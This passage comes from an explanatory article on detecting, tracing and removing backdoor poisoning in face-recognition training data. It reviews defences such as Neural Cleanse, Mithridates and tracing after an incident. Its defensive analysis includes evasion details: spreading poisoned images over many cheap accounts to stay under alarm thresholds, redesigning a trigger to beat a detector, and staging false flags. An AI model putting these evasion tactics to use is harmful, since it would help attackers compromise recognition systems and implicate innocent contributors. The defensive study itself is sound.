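Three of the defences try to repair a trained model. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign a given label to any picture, and flags labels for which this change is unusually small. It flagged no labels. Fine-pruning removes the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean pictures, then trains the model a little more. At best it lowered the attack success rate from 97.1% to 90.8%, and stronger settings ruined the model. I-BAU, a newer method, alternates between reconstructing a trigger and training the model to ignore it. It did better than the other two, but its results varied widely from round to round, and the backdoor still partly worked after 100 rounds.

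Another defence, anti-backdoor learning, is based on the observation that networks tend to learn poisoned samples unusually fast. It set aside 1% of the training pictures, about 500, as suspects. Only three were birds, and none of those three was poisoned. The backdoor still had a success rate of 98.47% in the final model.

The remaining defence, a detector that looks for fine-grained irregularities seldom found in natural photographs, had the most success. It flagged every picture with the original Narcissus trigger. When the researchers redesigned the trigger with this detector in mind, the detection rate fell to 59%. The redesign seems to have made the attack harder in another way, since they report a 90.3% success rate with 400 poisoned pictures instead of the usual 25. They don't say whether fewer would have been enough.

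Zeng and colleagues think the repairs fail because the trigger contains features as durable as those of real birds, so trying to remove it damages the model's recognition of birds first. This is plausible, since I-BAU began to reconstruct recognisable parts of ordinary objects before it had dealt with the trigger. But the tests cover only one dataset and one target class, and they do not include activation clustering or spectral signatures.

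A collector can also compare accuracy between classes, which takes very little effort. Zeng and colleagues found that this exposes the naive clean-label attack, where the attacker puts an arbitrary trigger on 70% of the target class's pictures. Accuracy on that class dropped from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. The Narcissus attack poisons too few pictures to create such a gap.

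### Asking chatbots to inspect faces

A more recent approach needs no training. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) showed each picture to five commercial chatbots that can read images and asked them to look for stickers, odd make-up, pasted-on glasses and other signs of tampering. If at least three reported something suspicious, the picture counted as poisoned.

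The test used 100 pictures from each of three datasets, two of them face collections. The vote caught all 27 poisoned faces, but it also flagged one of the 83 clean pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild (1.2%) and five of the 90 clean pictures from PubFig (5.6%). The abstract's claim of 100% detection is therefore true only of the poisoned pictures. The sample of poisoned faces is also small, since a method that misses one in ten would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time.

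The models' combined vote was not obviously better than the best single model. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either set of faces, but Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of the clean PubFig pictures. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

It is less clear what kind of attack the method can find. Wahida and colleagues say the poisoned pictures kept their correct labels, but in the caption to their examples they say they relabelled the pictures as the target. The prompt is also about visible features, which suits make-up and patches better than a faint pattern over the whole face. Ordinary sunglasses that somebody really wore would give a chatbot little reason to flag the picture.

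The second half of the method repairs flagged pictures by adding noise until a classifier recognises the right person again. The algorithm uses a classifier trained only on clean pictures, although Wahida and colleagues say that the method requires no trusted data. A collector with enough clean pictures to train that classifier would have less need of the untrusted ones.

On a collection of a million faces, the vote would take five million queries. At the error rates measured on the two face datasets, it would wrongly flag between 12,000 and 56,000 clean pictures. The collector would also be sending contributors' faces to outside companies.

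### Training with and without a group

Source records let the collector judge all the pictures from one source together. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). The collector groups the training data by source, such as device or supplier. For each group, he trains one model with the group and one without it, and compares the two on trusted test data. If the model trained without the group does better, he treats the group as suspect. Another version of the method works without trusted test data.

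Retraining a model without some of its data to measure that data's effect is an old idea, and grouping the data by supplier makes it practical. Testing each picture in a collection of a million would take a million training runs, whereas testing 20 suppliers takes 20 runs plus one on the full data. At eight minutes per run, roughly the time for a small CIFAR-10 model, that is less than three hours on one graphics card. With 50,000 individual contributors, it would take about nine months.

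The comparison works best on poison that does general damage. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so the comparison would give the collector no reason to suspect the attacker's group. A group of 20 pictures in a million is also too small to change the accuracy measurably, whatever it contains.

With selfies, every group also looks useful, including an attacker's, because a classifier trained without Alice's pictures cannot recognise Alice. The method is better suited to finding a bad supplier or a broken camera than one user with a trigger.

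### Counting alarms by contributor

Auditors can use source records with less work by running an ordinary detector on every picture and counting its alarms for each contributor. Suppose 50,000 people have each supplied 20 pictures, and 50 of the million pictures are poisoned. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of poisoned pictures and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones, which is better than most of the results above.

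This detector is of little use for judging individual pictures. It flags about 48 poisoned pictures and 10,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged picture in 200 is poisoned. A collector could discard every flagged picture and lose only about 1% of the data, but he would learn nothing about who attacked him.

The same alarms mean much more when the collector counts them by account. If false alarms are independent, the probability that an innocent contributor gets at least three in 20 pictures is

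1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ − 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.001.

About 50 innocent people out of 50,000 will exceed the limit. An attacker who splits his 50 pictures among three accounts has 16 or 17 in each, and all three accounts will almost certainly exceed it too. The collector then has about 53 accounts to check, few enough to examine by hand.

The attacker can avoid this by opening more accounts. The table shows what happens if he uses 50, with one poisoned picture and 19 clean ones in each.

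| Alarms needed to flag an account | Innocent accounts flagged | Attacker's accounts flagged, if he has 3 | Attacker's accounts flagged, if he has 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,100 | 3 | about 48 |
| 2 | about 840 | 3 | about 8 |
| 3 | about 50 | 3 | fewer than 1 |

With a limit of three alarms, one of the attacker's 50 accounts has about an even chance of being listed, but only because false alarms on its clean pictures push it over the limit. Nothing would distinguish it from the 50 innocent accounts on the list, and the other 49 poisoned pictures would stay in the dataset. At the phone-verification prices given earlier, 50 accounts can cost the attacker as little as $5.

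Counting alarms by label may help when counting them by account fails, because the poisoned pictures must all carry the target's name, however many accounts the attacker uses. Suppose a service lets several accounts upload pictures of the same person, and the target's class contains 20 honest pictures and the 50 poisoned ones. The collector would expect about 0.2 false alarms from the honest pictures but would find about 48 alarms under the target's name.

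This works because each person has few pictures. If the million pictures were divided into ten large classes, each class would have 1,000 false alarms, give or take 31, and an extra 48 in one of them would be easy to miss.

The weakest assumption here is that false alarms are independent. A detector that mistakes heavy make-up or a scratched lens for a trigger will make the same mistake on most of a person's pictures. In the extreme case, all 10,000 false alarms would fall on 500 people, 20 each. The collector would then flag 500 innocent people instead of 50, and they would look more suspicious than the attacker. He can check for this by looking at how alarms cluster in a part of the collection he trusts.

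### Testing the training process

The collector can also estimate how much poisoned data it would take to plant a backdoor in the model, without knowing whether the dataset contains any. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) designed a test for this in *Mithridates*.

The engineer plants a harmless backdoor. He takes a few pictures, covers 5% of each with a random pattern, gives them all the same false label, and trains a model. He repeats this with more and more poisoned pictures and records how often the pattern makes the model give new pictures the false label. The resistance point is roughly the amount of poison at which this success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values. Each measurement in the experiments took 27 training runs, with poison ratios from 0.001% to 1%.

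Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then searched for training settings that raise the resistance point without losing much accuracy. They varied settings engineers already adjust, such as the learning rate, batch size and amount of random noise in the labels. The table converts their percentages into numbers of training samples.

| Task | Resistance point, usual settings | Resistance point, safer settings | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
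|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 21 | 72 | 2.2 |
| Smiling or not (CelebA) | 50 | 197 | 1.4 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 51 | 128 | 3.3 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 10 | 39 | 1.3 |

Three images out of 50,000 were enough to get an ordinary CIFAR-10 model halfway to learning the test backdoor. Safer settings made every task 2.5 to 5.3 times harder to poison.

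They also helped against real attacks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a version of Narcissus with twice the usual limit on changes to the pictures, and its resistance point on CIFAR-10 rose from nine pictures to 33. For a single-pixel trigger, it rose from 97 to 294. But if the collector accepts 20 pictures per account, an attacker needs only two accounts to place 33 pictures, compared with one to place nine. Larger gains greatly reduced accuracy, which fell by 15 percentage points when the test backdoor was made about nine times harder to plant and by 42 when it was made about 100 times harder.

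Some classes lose more accuracy than others. In an experiment that removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the safer settings reduced accuracy on cats further. A model that learns less from small groups of unusual samples resists backdoors, but it also learns less about classes with few samples. In a face recognition system, that could mean more errors for the people who have uploaded the fewest pictures.

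The test backdoor is meant to be easier to learn than any realistic one, so that its resistance point is a lower limit for all of them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that attackers have no reason to poison a model with a trigger covering 5% or more of the picture, because a specially designed patch of that size can fool an unpoisoned model. That argument is weaker for faces, because ordinary sunglasses may cover that much of a cropped face without fooling an unpoisoned model, and a person at a door can wear them more easily than a garish patch. The lower limit is best treated as a rough guide for such triggers.

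The most practical use of the number is probably to set upload limits. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest using contributor quotas and more reliable sources to keep the attacker's share below the resistance point. If the test backdoor takes hold at 16 pictures, an attacker needs only one account under a limit of 20 pictures per account, but four under a limit of five. For federated learning, they measured resistance in participants. On CIFAR-10 with 100 users, the safer settings raised it from 4% to 9% of users.

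An engineer can run the test on data that are already poisoned, because a model can learn several backdoors at once without them interfering with each other. For the same reason, a good result doesn't mean the data are clean.

### Tracing an attack after it happens

All the checks so far have to find a trigger that nobody has seen. After an attack, however, the collector may have the picture that fooled the system. Shan and colleagues use this picture to trace the mistake back to the training samples that caused it.

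Their method estimates how each training sample has influenced the model's last layer and divides the samples into two groups, putting those with similar influence together. It then makes the model forget one group by training it a little further, so that it assigns equal probability to every label on that group but still classifies the rest correctly. Finally, it runs the altered model on the attacker's picture again.

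If the model gives the attacker's label at least as high a probability after unlearning a group, the method treats that group as clean and discards it. It then splits the remaining samples again, and repeats the process until it can't split or discard any more. For the yellow square trigger on CIFAR-10, the original model gave the attacker's label a probability of about 91%. That rose to about 98% after the model unlearned a clean group, and fell to about 0.1% after it unlearned the poisoned group.

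Samples need to be examined in groups because no single poisoned image causes the backdoor. An older method that estimates each sample's influence separately achieved less than 69% precision and recall on the same attack. On ImageNet, it had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

Shan and colleagues' method had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8% across nine combinations of attack and dataset. On VGGFace, which has 2.6 million pictures of faces, it reached 99.8% precision and 99.9% recall against a digital trigger in about three and a half hours. On the small set of faces with real glasses as the trigger, where spectral signatures had done badly, it reached 99.5% precision and 97.1% recall. The few poisoned pictures it missed there had contributed little to the backdoor, since leaving them out of training lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%, compared with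 1.02% for the same number of other poisoned pictures.

The researchers also tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked and tried to confuse it. In general, these attempts weakened the attack before they defeated the tracing. In one series of tests on VGGFace, the attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%, while tracing precision fell only to 94.1%.

The main doubt is whether tracing works when only a little of the data is poisoned. In the tests on images with false labels, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, which for VGGFace is about 262,000 pictures, more than anyone with a few accounts could supply. Tracing also worked on clean-label attacks that used fewer samples, but Narcissus was not among them. If only 50 pictures in a million are poisoned, the split into two groups may follow some natural difference between the pictures and leave the poisoned ones scattered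 among many unpoisoned ones.

Even a method with high precision can implicate many innocent people. On VGGFace, there was so much poison that the method wrongly flagged about 500 clean pictures despite its 99.8% precision. If those pictures had come from different users, it would have implicated up to 500 innocent people. Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag", where an attacker stages an incident so that the tracing points to an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

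Some incidents have nothing to do with training data. The attacker may have found a pattern that fools any model, or the system may simply have made a mistake. Then forgetting either group should disturb the wrong answer, so the method stops after one round. It correctly stopped there in every test, with 100 pictures for each combination of dataset and type of error.

Federated learning needs a different method, because the coordinator never sees the training data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present one in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. They found that defences applied during training often do little when participants' data differ greatly or when many participants are malicious. Both conditions are likely when face images are collected through accounts that are easy to obtain.

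### Removing the culprit's data

Once the collector knows which samples are bad, he can look up who sent them. Removing everything from that account is usually safer than removing only the samples found by tracing. Tracing with a recall of 97.1% would miss one or two of 50 poisoned pictures, and the attacker's unflagged pictures add little to the dataset. If the bad pictures all came through one supplier or one compromised server, the collector should also check what else came through it.

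The collector then has to retrain the model without those data. The quick forgetting step in Shan and colleagues' method is good enough to compare two groups, but they designed it as an approximation, and it doesn't guarantee that every trace is gone. Further training on clean data is not a reliable substitute either, since it reduced the effect of planted text in Graf and colleagues' experiments but did not remove it. After retraining, the collector can run the new model on the picture from the incident and check that it no longer produces the attacker's label.

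A company that bought a finished model can do none of this itself, because it has neither the training data nor the source records.

### What to record, and for how long

These checks require different records. Counting alarms requires an account tag and a label for every picture. Looking for a common origin also requires each picture's upload time and the route by which it arrived. Checking for false labels requires a record of who assigned each label. Tracing requires the training pictures, a list of the pictures used to train each version of the model, and the picture that the attacker showed to the camera.

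Shan and colleagues point out that these records are useful as evidence only if nobody has tampered with them. An attacker who can edit the records can blame somebody else, so the people who manage the pictures should not be able to edit the records.

In May 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published *AI Data Security* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It advises organisations to track where their data came from, verify the data with hashes and digital signatures, and keep a signed log that allows additions but no edits. NIST's taxonomy from the same year mainly classifies attacks and defences rather than setting out a procedure. For backdoors, it covers cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting finished models.

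Checking signatures on contributed files suits a company with a few suppliers better than one with 50,000 users. A signature can prove that a file came from a certain account and hasn't been changed since, but it doesn't show whether the person behind the account is honest or how many other accounts they have.

For faces, keeping such records also conflicts with privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to biometric data used to identify a person, and in many cases it lets people demand that a company erase their data. Illinois requires companies to destroy scans of face geometry once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. A collector who deletes the training pictures after a year protects the contributors, but any backdoor stays in the model, and the collector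 can no longer trace it if someone first uses it in the second year.

Anonymous account tags are a reasonable compromise for some of the checks. They are enough for Dawson and colleagues' defence and for counting alarms by account, but they cannot show that one person runs 50 accounts. To detect that, the collector has to compare phone numbers, payment details or devices, which anonymity is supposed to hide.

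He can limit the exposure by replacing each phone number with a code computed with a secret key, and giving the key to someone outside the audit team. Two accounts with the same number then get the same code, and the auditors never see the number. The key is needed because there are few enough phone numbers that anyone could otherwise compute every code and look up the match. But this method finds only attackers who reuse a number, and the vendors in the Cambridge study sell a new one for every account.
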